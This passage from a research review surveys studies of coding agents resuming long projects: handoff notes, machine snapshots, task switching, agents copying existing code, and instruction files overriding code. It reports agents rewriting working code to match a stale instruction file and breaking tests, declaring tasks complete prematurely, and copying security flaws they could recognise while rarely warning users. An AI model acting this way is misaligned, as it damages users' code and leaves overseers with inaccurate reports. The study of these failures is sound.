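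The gain in solved tasks was much smaller. With the full log, Qwen solved 17 tasks that it failed with the files alone, but failed 6 that it solved with only the files. With free-form notes, the counts were 16 and 7, a difference that could be due to chance. Devstral benefited more, with gains of 9 to 15 points that were too large to attribute to chance. A new Qwen session could evidently work out most of what it needed from the files, but it took about twice as many steps.

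This also helps reconcile KC and Budathoki's study with CompAct-Bench, where a summary raised the success rate by about 14 points at the later cuts, partly because agents that had to search for something soon ran out of actions. KC and Budathoki's agents had room to search, so they lost less accuracy but took more time.

### Unfinished, finished and failing work

The overall solved rates combine very different takeovers. In 110 of the 181 cases, the predecessor's code didn't yet pass the official tests, and the successor had to finish the work. These cases most resemble a long project, and the successors rarely succeeded in them.

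| Successor, 110 unfinished cases | Files only | Full event log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23.6% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| Gemma | 17.3% | 23.6% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Devstral | 13.6% | 24.5% | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Qwen finished three to five more tasks out of 110 with notes than without them, while Gemma did slightly worse with notes. Even with a record of everything the predecessor had done, no successor finished more than 28% of the tasks, so the main obstacle was probably how hard the tasks were for models of this size. The tasks were issues that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours.

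Successors could also break the 61 repositories that already passed the official tests. Devstral broke 14 of them with the files alone and one with free-form notes. This difference of 13 accounts for most of the 17 extra tasks that Devstral solved with free-form notes overall. Working code looks much like code that almost works, so a successor that can't see the earlier test results may keep changing it. A session also needs to know what an earlier session checked before it can confidently stop early.

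Successors working from the files alone did worst in the 31 takeovers that began just after the predecessor's first edit in response to a failed test. With only the files, Qwen needed a median of 122 events and solved 11 of the 31, compared with 15 when it had the full log and 14 with either kind of notes. Devstral solved 6 with the files alone and 11 or 12 with any record of the earlier work. Gemma again gained nothing from notes. The differences are only a few tasks, but they are what KC and Budathoki would expect, since the files keep the edit but not the test failure that prompted it.

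The reduction in effort is the better-supported result. When the researchers repeated 40 of the Qwen takeovers three times each, the log or notes again cut the median number of events by 43 to 59%. They also ran all three models as predecessors, which produced 510 interruption points. In all nine pairings of predecessor and successor, a successor with the full log needed fewer events than one with only the files.

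All of these models are open-weight, have 24 to 31 billion parameters, and ran in the same agent framework. They are far weaker than the models people now use for long projects. A stronger successor might reconstruct its predecessor's reasoning from the files in fewer steps, which would make notes less useful, but it might also make better use of the notes. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

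### What notes can carry and how they fail

The files show the work that survived. If a session tried an approach, saw it fail and removed it, the current code contains no trace of the attempt. The code also doesn't list the options the session rejected or the step it was about to take. A later session may therefore repeat the failed attempt, and CompAct-Bench suggests that it often will. Among failed continuations in that benchmark, agents repeated completed work 18 points more often when the summary had left out an important fact.

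The structured notes in the takeover experiment have fields for most of what is missing:

- the source files that changed
- the last test command and its result
- the work completed and the failures observed
- what remains uncertain and what may need undoing
- the recommended next action

A program fills in the changed files and the last test command from the logs, so a model can't misreport them. A model writes the remaining fields.

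How a note describes a rejected option matters. In one of the web-research tasks of Chen and colleagues, the agent had found an article that fitted a rare clue but had eight authors when the question required seven. All twelve summaries recorded the mismatch. Three treated the article as ruled out, one listed the mismatch without suggesting a next step, and eight left the question open, for instance by suggesting that one author might not count. The agent succeeded with each of the first four. With five of the other eight, it used up all 39 actions, many of them on rechecking the article. This was a single task and did not involve coding, but the same thing could happen with a progress note that says a library "has problems" when the session had decided against using it.

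Notes can also mislead. In individual runs, KC and Budathoki found that a compact note sometimes kept the general story but dropped the exact test command or warning that the successor needed. Some successors trusted the predecessor's interpretation too much and continued an unproductive approach. Some successors given the full log lost time separating failed attempts from useful evidence.

No format worked best on every issue. On one issue from Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the successor with the full log succeeded. On another Sphinx issue, only the successor with structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the existing repair. On an issue from pytest, a testing tool, the successors with the full log and the free-form notes succeeded. The successor with structured notes failed, and its notes left it unclear whether the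 tests had passed.

A model wrote these notes from the predecessor's complete log after the interruption. In Anthropic's harness, the session writes its own progress notes as its last step, so a session that crashes or runs out of context may leave none. A harness that saves the transcript could have a model write the missing notes afterwards in much the same way.

### Progress outside the project folder

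Some of a session's progress may not be in the repository. An agent may install packages, fill a database or start a server, and Git records none of this. These changes may still be there if the next session runs on the same machine, but they are gone if it starts in a new container or from a fresh copy of the repository.

Graviet and Shah (2026) measured this loss in *Returning to Development States* with a task in which an agent had to repair an inventory service. The agent's progress depended on a database stored outside the Git repository. They saved the machine's state partway through and had a new agent, using Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, continue with 200,000 tokens. From a snapshot of the whole machine, the new agent succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts, using 21,000 to 41,000 tokens in each success. With the saved code changes but without the database, it failed all 5 attempts.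 It also failed all 5 when it started over.

Because the researchers designed the task so that the code changes alone would fall short, it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. In the one failure from a full snapshot, the machine held the database and all the earlier progress, but the agent started the server and declared the task complete without noticing that it still had to apply a migration, which is a scripted change to a database's structure.

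On ordinary tasks, a full snapshot gave no advantage. On `extract-elf`, a task from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, agents that started from the saved code changes or from replayed commands succeeded in all 4 attempts, while agents that started from a full snapshot often ran out of tokens. When the useful progress is in the files, a start script such as Anthropic's `init.sh` can rebuild much of the rest.

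The same study found that it can be better to discard half-finished work. It compared two methods on five Terminal-Bench tasks, allowing a million tokens for each attempt at a task. One method spent the tokens on three fresh tries from the original state. The other made one try and saved snapshots along the way. If that try failed, up to two new agents continued from a promising snapshot. Fresh tries solved the task in 17 of 25 cases, and continuing from snapshots solved it in 6 of 25.

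Graviet and Shah give several reasons. The first try and its successors shared one budget, so each got only part of it. The program that picked the snapshots relied on signs of activity, such as edited files and successful commands, which don't reliably indicate progress. Each successor also had to relearn how the project worked. One successor used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh try used about 90,000 tokens over 11 steps. And when a snapshot contained a plausible but wrong implementation, the successor tended to work around it instead of questioning it.

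This looks like the opposite of the result in CompAct-Bench, where new agents did better starting from half-finished files than from the original repository at every cut. The results probably differ because CompAct-Bench took its half-finished repositories from runs that went on to succeed, so every edit was at least compatible with a solution. The files in the snapshot study came mostly from runs that had failed. When a harness starts a new session after a crash, it can't determine which kind of repository it has, and neither can the new session until it runs some tests.

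The snapshot study provides only limited evidence. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, it covers one small model and a few tasks, and its first author works for Daytona, which makes the snapshot system the study used. The main result is unfavorable to that system, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

### Agents that alternate between unfinished tasks

An agent can also lose track of a task even when it still has the conversation. Developers often leave one task unfinished, ask an agent to work on another, and come back later. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this switching with 200 tasks from 19 Python projects. Each task is a series of requests that add to earlier ones, reconstructed from the original project's issues and code reviews.

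Every agent did each task in two sessions. In one, it received the task's requests one after another. In the other, it also worked on four unfinished tasks from the same project between those requests. The second kind of session typically had 22 requests and 15 switches between tasks, and returned to the main task three times. Each task's files stayed in their own folder, and each request named the folder to work in. Only the final code for the main task counted towards the score.

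This is effectively a resumed session, because the agent never starts with an empty conversation, although its harness may compact the conversation when it grows long. Even so, all seven agents did worse when they alternated between tasks. The share of tasks solved fell by 6 to 15 percentage points, with an average drop of 11.5. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code fell from 53.5% to 41.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex fell from 52.5% to 38.0%. The later stages of the main task alone used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as a whole uninterrupted session. By then the conversation included the work on the other tasks, and the model probably had to process much of it again at every step.

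The loss was larger when the other tasks concerned different parts of the project, at 14.9 points compared with 8.1 for tasks in the same source folders. Nearby work may have given the agent useful knowledge of the same code, but the two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison can't confirm that.

One failure involved how Click, a library for building command-line programs, should treat a default value of `True`. The first request set a rule with an exception for simple yes-or-no options, and a later one extended the rule to defaults that a function computes. When the agent worked without interruptions, its code passed every test. When it alternated between this task and other work, it included the exception in the new part but left the older part without it. Its own checks passed, but the code failed four of the seven tests for the new behaviour. The code on disk showed what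 the agent had written earlier, but not that it fell short of the first request, which was by then far back in the conversation.

A fresh session would be worse off, because it wouldn't have the first request unless someone had written it down. The prompts in the takeover experiment and CompAct-Bench always repeated the whole task. In a long project, the session has to get the task from a task list or a folder of specifications.

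In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol returned to the right folder and wrote the intended repair for Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. When it was asked to submit the work in the final request, it inspected the changes in all five folders but never produced a usable submission.

Chang and colleagues then added a module to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The first part selects the pieces of the conversation that belong to the current task. The second keeps a short record of each task's goal, requirements, progress, pending work, relevant files and open questions, much like progress notes. They tested the module with two models.

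| Model in OpenCode | Session | Unmodified | With selected history | With selected history and task records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Uninterrupted | 46.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| | Alternating | 31.5% | 42.5% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Uninterrupted | 49.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| | Alternating | 43.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% |

With the other tasks' history removed and task records added, the models did about as well when they alternated between tasks as when they worked without interruption. Most of the improvement came from removing the history. The task records added 4.5 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 2 points for GLM-5.3, or 9 and 4 tasks out of 200, with one run per task. The researchers also chose the 200 tasks partly based on the results of earlier runs, so the original loss may be larger or smaller on other tasks.

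## Does existing code decide how the next session writes new code?

A new session that knows what to build still has to choose how to build it, and several versions would usually pass the tests. The web-service study by Zhu and colleagues measured how much the existing code in the repository determines that choice. Each agent ran each condition 15 times, each time in a fresh session on a new copy of the repository. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex.

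Stage 1 measured the agents' defaults and Stage 2 the effect of precedent. In a third stage, written rules usually prevailed over the code.

### What agents write without an example

The service has six endpoints, each in its own file. Three create, update and list tasks, and three do the same for projects. The new endpoint had to return one task from a given project. For Stage 1, the researchers kept only the database setup and the data model, which defines what a task and a project contain, so the agents had to decide one of six details without an example to copy.

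| Detail | What agents wrote by default | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Format of IDs | A number, `1` | Text, `"1"` |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Yes-or-no fields | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Response format | The task's data alone | The same data wrapped in a field called `data` |
| Missing task | The endpoint builds the error response itself | The endpoint raises an error that a central function turns into a response |
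| Priority labels | A lookup table | A chain of if-else statements |

All 360 runs passed the hidden tests, and 359 chose the default, all but one Sonnet run on priority labels. Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to write the required behaviour. Sending an ID as text, for example, needs a conversion that the task gives no reason for.

These defaults still depend partly on the repository. The data model stored IDs as whole numbers, so an agent that returned them unchanged would send a number. Stage 1 therefore shows what agents do on this task when no endpoint exists, and their defaults may differ in other projects. All four agents started from the same choices, so different starting preferences can't explain why they later reacted differently to the same code.

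### What agents write when the code does the opposite

To test IDs in Stage 2, the researchers changed only `"id": task.id` to `"id": str(task.id)` in some of the restored files. When all six endpoints used the opposite of the default, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs. For priority labels, 59 of 60 runs used a lookup table when there were no examples, and none did when every endpoint used if-else statements.

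The researchers also tested mixed repositories, in which some files used one option and the rest used the opposite. They call the three task files local, because the new endpoint also deals with tasks, and the three project files siblings. The table shows how many runs used the option in the second column, depending on which files used it. Each count is out of 60 runs, 15 from each agent, except that one ID run could not be classified.

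| Detail | Option counted | In one task file | In two task files | In all three task files | In all three project files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of IDs | Text | 13 of 59 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| Field names | `projectId` | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no fields | `is_completed` | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Response format | Wrapped in `data` | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| Missing task | Central error function | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
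| Priority labels | Lookup table | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |
| All six details | | 21% | 49% | 96% | 4% |

New endpoints sent IDs as text more often when more of the existing task files did. When no file used text IDs, the new endpoint sent a number in every run. About a fifth of new endpoints used text when one task file did, and about four fifths did when two task files used it. When all three task files used text, every new endpoint did too, although the three project files still used numbers.

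The number of example files agents needed before they switched varied by convention and by agent. For `is_completed`, they ignored one or two examples almost entirely and switched only when all three task files agreed. For errors, a single file was enough in nearly half the runs. With one text-ID file, Sonnet sent text in 10 of 15 runs and GPT-6 Sol in 1. With one lookup-table file, GPT-6 Sol used a lookup table in 12 runs and Sonnet in 4. It is therefore hard to predict whether the next session will follow a convention or copy an exception that an earlier session made in one place.

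### Why the project files had so little effect

Three task files led to adoption in 347 of 360 runs, while three project files did so in only 13. In all 45 runs that tested text IDs in project files, Sonnet used the task files' format, even though the project files were in its context each time and the conflicting formats came up in 22 of the transcripts.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference for most details. For example, when only the project files used text IDs, the task files used numbers, which the agents also preferred by default, so the agents had two reasons not to copy the project files. Priority labels are a harder test because only the task files used if-else statements, while the project files used a lookup table, which was also the agents' default. The agents still wrote if-else statements in 53 of 60 runs.

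Project files did affect the new code when they agreed with the task files. When only the task files wrapped their responses in `data`, Sonnet wrapped its response in 8 of 15 runs and Opus in 9. When the project files also used the wrapper, both agents used it every time.

The task files deal with the same kind of data as the new endpoint and are in the same part of the repository. Zhu and colleagues changed both properties together, so they can't tell which one made the agents prefer those files.

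### Where an example sits

In the mixed repositories, adding an example also changed which files contained examples. The researchers therefore ran another test, keeping the number of examples fixed and moving them between the task files. The table shows how many of 15 runs adopted the changed detail.

| Detail and agent | Create | Update | List | Create and update | Create and list | Update and list |
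|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text IDs, Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11–15 | 11–15 | 11–15 |
| Text IDs, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Text IDs, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| `projectId`, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 9 |

GPT-6 Sol gave the most extreme result. It never sent text IDs when the create and update files did, but it sent them in all 15 runs when the researchers moved one of those two examples from the create file to the list file. For field names, Sonnet followed one example in the list file more often than two examples in the other files. Opus showed no clear effect of location.

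Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the list file mattered so much. One possibility is that listing tasks is the closest match to the new endpoint, since both retrieve tasks without changing them, and the agent imitated the closest match. If so, a single careless file could strongly influence later work when it is the one most like the next feature.

### Four existing projects

The researchers repeated the comparison between local and sibling files in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote the existing endpoints to use one pattern or the other, then asked agents to add a new endpoint. They tested only errors and response format.

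Of 960 runs, 948 passed the hidden tests, and the researchers could classify how 945 of those handled errors. All 945 used the same method as the local endpoints, whichever method that was, and changing the sibling endpoints made no difference.

The response format matched the local code in 355 of the 417 successful runs (85%). However, in 207 of the 417 runs the local endpoints returned plain data, which the agents had already preferred in Stage 1. The other 210 runs are more informative because the local endpoints wrapped their data, and the agents copied the wrapper in 148 of them (70%). The results varied widely between projects.

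| Project | Sonnet 4.6 copied the wrapper | GPT-6 Sol copied the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| FastAPI RealWorld (Python) | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| FastAPI Clean Example (Python) | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Go REST API (Go) | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| ExpressJS API (TypeScript) | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Sonnet never copied the wrapper in the Go project and always copied it in the TypeScript one. The researchers don't explain the difference, but it means the near-perfect copying in the small test service doesn't carry over to every choice in a real project. They also didn't test whether the number or location of examples matters outside their own service.

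### Do agents copy code without being told to?

The Stage 2 figure of 359 in 360 partly reflects agents following instructions, because the prompt told them to follow existing conventions. Zhu and colleagues included this instruction because many projects give it to their contributors, but they don't report results without it. In the open-source projects, agents received no guidance about the choice itself, but they may still have been given a general instruction to follow conventions.

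*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) compares agents given the same task in repositories that differed only in whether the existing code was secure. The default prompt mentioned neither existing code nor security. Other runs added an instruction either to explore the repository and follow its structure and style, or to be careful not to bring in bugs from existing code.

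One experiment used 20 tasks from five real projects in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg. Programs in these languages manage their own memory, and a missing check can let an attacker make them read or write outside the space they reserved. The researchers removed a piece of code where this kind of flaw had once occurred and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. They varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure or insecure. The agent's code counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer did.

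In one task from the smart-card software OpenSC, the agent must write code that builds a file path by adding a two-byte identifier to a folder's path. The secure version first checks that the longer path fits in its reserved space. Another file, for a different type of card, contains similar logic. GPT-5.6 Sol included a check in its new code when that file had one. After the researchers deleted the check from that file, the agent left it out of the new code too, and the attack succeeded.

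Across all 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of runs when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. For the five agents tested, the gap between the two rates ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4, even though they had not been told to copy anything. Telling the agents to follow the project's style increased the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about existing code, or generally reminding them to write secure code, reduced it to between 11 and 32 points.

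Agents imitate nearby code by default, and an instruction to follow conventions makes them do it more. The sentence in Stage 2 therefore probably raised the figures of Zhu and colleagues, though we can't tell from the security study by how much. An agent has a good reason to reject an insecure pattern but none to reject an ID in text form, so it might copy harmless details even more readily than security flaws.

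The 35-point gap combines the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones, because the C and C++ tasks had no version without similar code. The researchers also picked places where similar code existed. Of 804 candidate flaws confined to a single function, an automated search found similar code elsewhere for 253, and the researchers reviewed about 50 of those by hand to choose the final 20. The result therefore applies to new code that has a close precedent, which by this count is perhaps a third of single-function cases.

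### Copying from code the task didn't need

In a neutral version of the second experiment, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a total of 96 small web applications, some in an otherwise empty project and others next to finished applications unrelated to the task.

On average, the share of new applications that worked and passed every security test was 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with no neighbours, and 4.4 points higher with secure neighbours. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition, so a 3.4-point drop is about ten applications, and chance could account for much of one agent's decline. But the share moved in the same direction for all three agents, and when the prompt told them to follow the existing style, five neighbours had a larger effect than one.

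The much smaller effect here fits the explanation Sun and colleagues give. An agent filling a gap in FFmpeg has to read the surrounding code, while an agent writing a separate application can ignore nearby code. That explanation is also consistent with the weak effect of project files in the web-service study, where agents mostly copied the code closest to their task.

The type of flaw mattered too. When the neighbouring code had flaws that couldn't occur in the new application, the application's security changed little and in no consistent direction, even when the agents were told to follow the existing style. The agents reproduced patterns that fitted what they were writing, but seeing bad code didn't make them careless in general.

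Compared with the instruction to follow the existing style, the warning about existing code reduced both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code instead of picking out the good parts. The general security reminder made applications written without neighbours considerably more secure, but insecure neighbours still made the results worse for all three agents.

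### Agents could often recognise the flaws they copied

Ignorance doesn't fully explain why the agents copied these flaws. For three agents, Sun and colleagues reopened conversations in which the agent had written vulnerable C or C++ code and asked whether the new code contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agent said it had followed other code, and that code contained a similar flaw.

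A model's explanation of its own choice may be inaccurate, since the model writes it afterwards and can see the similar code in its conversation. The explanations alone would be weak evidence, but they are consistent with the experiment, in which changing the other code changed the result.

The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in its final message in 11.8% of vulnerable cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 never did. In a long project, the next session would find one more insecure example in the code and usually no warning in the last session's report. A review step after each change might catch many of these flaws, because the agents did much better when asked to look.

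### Commented-out code and unfinished code

Agents can also pick up flaws from code that no longer runs. Programmers often disable code by commenting it out, and a session may do the same to an approach it abandons. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested how defective commented-out code affects the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The assistants wrote more defective code when it was present, up to 58.17%. They also completed defects that were only partly written in the comments, so they were doing more than copying text. Telling them to ignore the commented-out code reduced defects by at most 21.84%.

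Earlier studies found similar results for code completion, in which a model continues a partly written program. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found that models given partial code with a potential bug did worse than models given only a description of the problem. Today's agents can run tests and search a project, which those older models couldn't do, but the insecure code still affected them.

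### Evidence that agents depart from conventions

Observations of agents in real projects fit less well with near-perfect copying. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of instruction files, cites earlier work in which agents' proposed changes needed substantial revision to meet project conventions. It also cites a study in which 36% of agents' commits that changed tests added mocks (simple stand-ins for real components), compared with 26% of other contributors' commits that changed tests.

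These figures don't directly contradict the experiments, which used small repositories or tasks with a close match nearby and measured one detail at a time. In a real project, the relevant precedent may be in a file the agent never opens, or parts of the project may follow different conventions. Existing code seems to have a strong effect when the agent sees a clear example of what it is about to write, but agents will often have no such example.

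### Tidy and messy code

Existing code can also affect how much work a session does. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in tidiness, measured by the number of warnings from SonarQube, a program that checks code for poor style and likely errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks, ten times each in the tidier and the messier version, for a total of 660 runs.

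The agent passed about 91% of the hidden tests on tidy code and 92% on messy code, a negligible difference. On tidy code it read 7% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. In one task on a Java library, the tidy version had short, clearly named functions in place of ones several hundred lines long, so the agent could search for the right place by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. But on 11 of the 27 tasks designed to test the effect, the agent used more tokens with the tidy code, in some cases because the logic was spread over more places.

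Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so they have an interest in showing that tidiness matters. They also didn't check how tidy the agent's own code was, so their study can't show whether agents imitate messy code the way they imitate an ID format.

### Code from the agent's own earlier sessions

None of these experiments exactly reproduces a long project, where a session reads code that earlier sessions of the same agent wrote. Zhu and colleagues built their service by hand. The insecure neighbours in the study by Sun and colleagues come closer, because two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the first versions. Among the versions with the fewest functional errors, the researchers preferred those that failed the most security tests, which means a model had introduced many of the flaws. They then repaired and adjusted the code, and a different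 model added the next application.

An agent might treat its own earlier code differently, for example because it resembles what the agent would write anyway. In Stage 1, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. A project written entirely by such agents would mostly contain those defaults, so a new session would produce the same code whether or not it copied.

Precedent should matter more when the first choice could easily have gone another way, such as how to divide a program into modules, where to store data, or which library to use. Different sessions might choose differently, but every later session would find the first one's choice already in the code. Zhu and colleagues couldn't test this, because all six of their details had an almost unanimous default and involved only a few lines of code. A later session can also change a few lines easily, whereas changing how a project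 stores its data may mean rewriting most of the project. An agent might therefore keep a large early decision because replacing it would take too much work, even if it wouldn't have copied that decision as a matter of style.

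## Which prevails when written instructions and existing code disagree?

An agent tends to copy nearby code when it has no other guidance, but a project's written rules can contradict that code. This can happen when a team adopts a new convention while the whole repository still follows the old one, or when the code changes and nobody updates the instruction file. A new session then receives conflicting guidance on how to write new code.

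### A new rule against unanimous code

The third stage of the web-service study by Zhu and colleagues tests what happens when someone adopts a new convention. The researchers chose a target option and made all six existing endpoints use the opposite, so no file in the repository supported the target. They tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol this way on two details, sending IDs as text and wrapping the response in a `data` field.

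The task description came in four versions, with no guidance about the detail, a written rule, a code example, or both the rule and the example. The rule for IDs required them to be text and gave this requirement precedence over the existing endpoints. The example for IDs was `"id": str(task.id)`, with no statement about priority. The table shows how many of 15 runs passed the hidden tests and used the target.

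| Target and agent | No guidance | Written rule | Code example | Rule and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text IDs, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Text IDs, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| `data` wrapper, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| `data` wrapper, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| All, out of 60 | 0 | 59 | 38 | 60 |

The written rule succeeded in 59 of 60 runs and the example in 38. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, while Sonnet ignored the text-ID example in all 15 runs. This is odd because a single task file with text IDs had led Sonnet to use text in 10 of 15 runs in the mixed repositories. Zhu and colleagues interpret an example as one more precedent competing with the existing ones, and a stated priority as settling the conflict.

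When a project is changing its conventions gradually and a session rewrites only one file in the new style, the next session may not follow that example. A written instruction stating the new rule and its priority over existing code would be much more reliable.

The researchers also tested whether the position of the rule matters. In 180 further runs, they gave the agent no rule, put the rule in the task description, or put it in the instruction file that the harness loads. The agent never used the target without the rule, and it used the target in all 60 runs for each of the two placements. The test can't rule out a difference of up to about 6 percentage points between the placements. The instruction file suits a long project better because nobody has to repeat the rule.

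The result also held in the four open-source web services. The existing endpoints returned plain data, but a rule in the instruction file required the agent to wrap the response in `data`. None of the 120 runs without the rule added the wrapper, while 117 of the 120 runs with it added the wrapper and passed the tests. The three failures were all Sonnet runs on FastAPI RealWorld. In the Go project, Sonnet had never copied the wrapper from existing code in 30 runs, but added it in all 15 runs with the rule.

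### Outdated files against current code

The rules in these experiments included their own priority and reflected a current decision. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" does neither, and may have been true only when it was written. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studied lines of this kind.

One experiment used 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Each feature involved four or five conflicts in which the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file required another. For example, the code might report messages through Python's logging system while the file required `print`. There were 16 kinds of conflict in total, and each appeared in both directions across the projects, so a model's preference for one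 convention couldn't explain the result. The prompt contained only the feature request, which didn't mention conventions.

Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project twice under two conditions, for 320 runs in total. In one condition, the agents received the projects as described. In the other, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects.

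Without the sentence, the agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. Both agents usually followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were choices about money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

Claude Code's final reply mentioned the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs, and 86.2% of the choices in those runs still followed CLAUDE.md. One reply listed four existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md, treating the working code as the source in error.

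Codex mentioned the conflict between AGENTS.md and the existing code in only 2 of 80 replies. In 60 runs it followed AGENTS.md without comment, and in the other 20 it rewrote existing code to match. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from 9 files. When Xu and Wu restored the original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, AGENTS.md required plain text constants where the code used an enumeration (a named set of allowed values). Codex replaced the enumeration, and the tests could no longer import it.

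Rewriting existing code to match an outdated instruction file would affect later sessions more than a mismatch in new code would. The rewrite changes the precedent, so an agent in the next session would see no conflict between the code and the file.

### When the written rule is the worse choice

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, put ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md and made the existing code contradict four or all ten of them. In some versions the document required the better practice and the code showed the worse one. In others they swapped the two, to test whether agents were following the document or would have chosen the better practice anyway.

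In all 39 trials, across four agent configurations, the agents followed the document on every contested decision. When the document required floating-point numbers for money, which can introduce rounding errors, the agents used them even though the existing code used whole cents. None of them edited the code that contradicted the document, whereas Codex did in Xu and Wu's experiment.

In a further test, the existing code always followed the better practice, and the researchers gave the agents a correct style document, no document, or one that required the worse practice. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions with the correct document, 33% with none and 0% with the wrong one. On this measure, deleting an outdated style document would be better than keeping it.

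The 33% is surprisingly low next to the near-perfect copying that Zhu and colleagues found in a repository whose examples all agreed. Their prompt told agents to follow existing conventions, and their examples closely matched the new endpoint, which may account for part of the difference. The test that produced the 33% also had no baseline that omitted both the document and the code examples, so some of the 33% may be what the models would have written anyway.

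### Why the file prevails

Xu and Wu attribute the effect to how each source reaches the model. Claude Code and Codex put the instruction file in a user message before the task. Claude Code introduces it with a notice that ends, "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written." The model sees the existing code only as tool output, after the agent opens a file.

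AI companies train models to give system and user messages priority over tool output, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. This protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a web page or file that the agent will read. But according to Xu and Wu, it also gives an outdated line in an instruction file high priority as an instruction, while the current code gets low priority as tool output. Wording adds to the problem, because developers often write descriptions of the code as commands.

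Claude Code's emphatic notice evidently doesn't fully account for the result, since Codex adds no such notice and followed the instruction file even more often. The explanation also correctly predicted that an agent would follow the file after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction favouring the code would reverse the result. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to move the same rule from the instruction file to a file that the agent opens with a tool, and change nothing else.

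Two results from the other studies suggest that the route by which guidance reaches the agent is only part of the cause. In the third stage of Zhu and colleagues' study, the written rule and the code example were both in the task description, but the example succeeded far less often. An explicit instruction seems to count for more than a demonstration, even when both are part of the user's request. In Mohammadi and colleagues' study, the agents probably opened STYLE.md with a tool, as they did the code, because harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex don't load a file with that name by default. They still followed it every time. The study doesn't establish whether the document's authority, its written form or the order of reading made the difference.

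### What this would mean for progress notes

In Anthropic's 2025 harness, the agent opens the progress notes itself at the start of each session, so it receives them as tool output, just as it does the code. Any conclusion drawn from this about conflicts between notes and code is inference, because none of these experiments compared runs with a rule in an instruction file to runs with the same rule in a progress file.

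If Xu and Wu's explanation is complete, progress notes should have no built-in advantage over code. Suppose one session decides that the web service should send IDs as text and records this in its notes, but runs out of time before changing any endpoints. The next session would read the note and six files that still use numbers, all as tool output, and might well follow the files. If the same note were in CLAUDE.md, the session would probably follow it instead.

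The STYLE.md result suggests the opposite. If agents obey a written standard they open themselves, they may also obey clear rules in progress notes. In another test by Mohammadi and colleagues, the workspace contained a document with sixteen rules, and the agents then worked through up to 96 unrelated tasks. In all seven trials, they followed every rule throughout without reopening the document, even after the conversation reached about 140,000 tokens.

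The harness prompt may also lead the agent to treat the notes as more than information, because the instruction to read them and continue from them comes from the user. The takeover experiment by KC and Budathoki can't settle this, because the researchers put the notes in the successor's first prompt.

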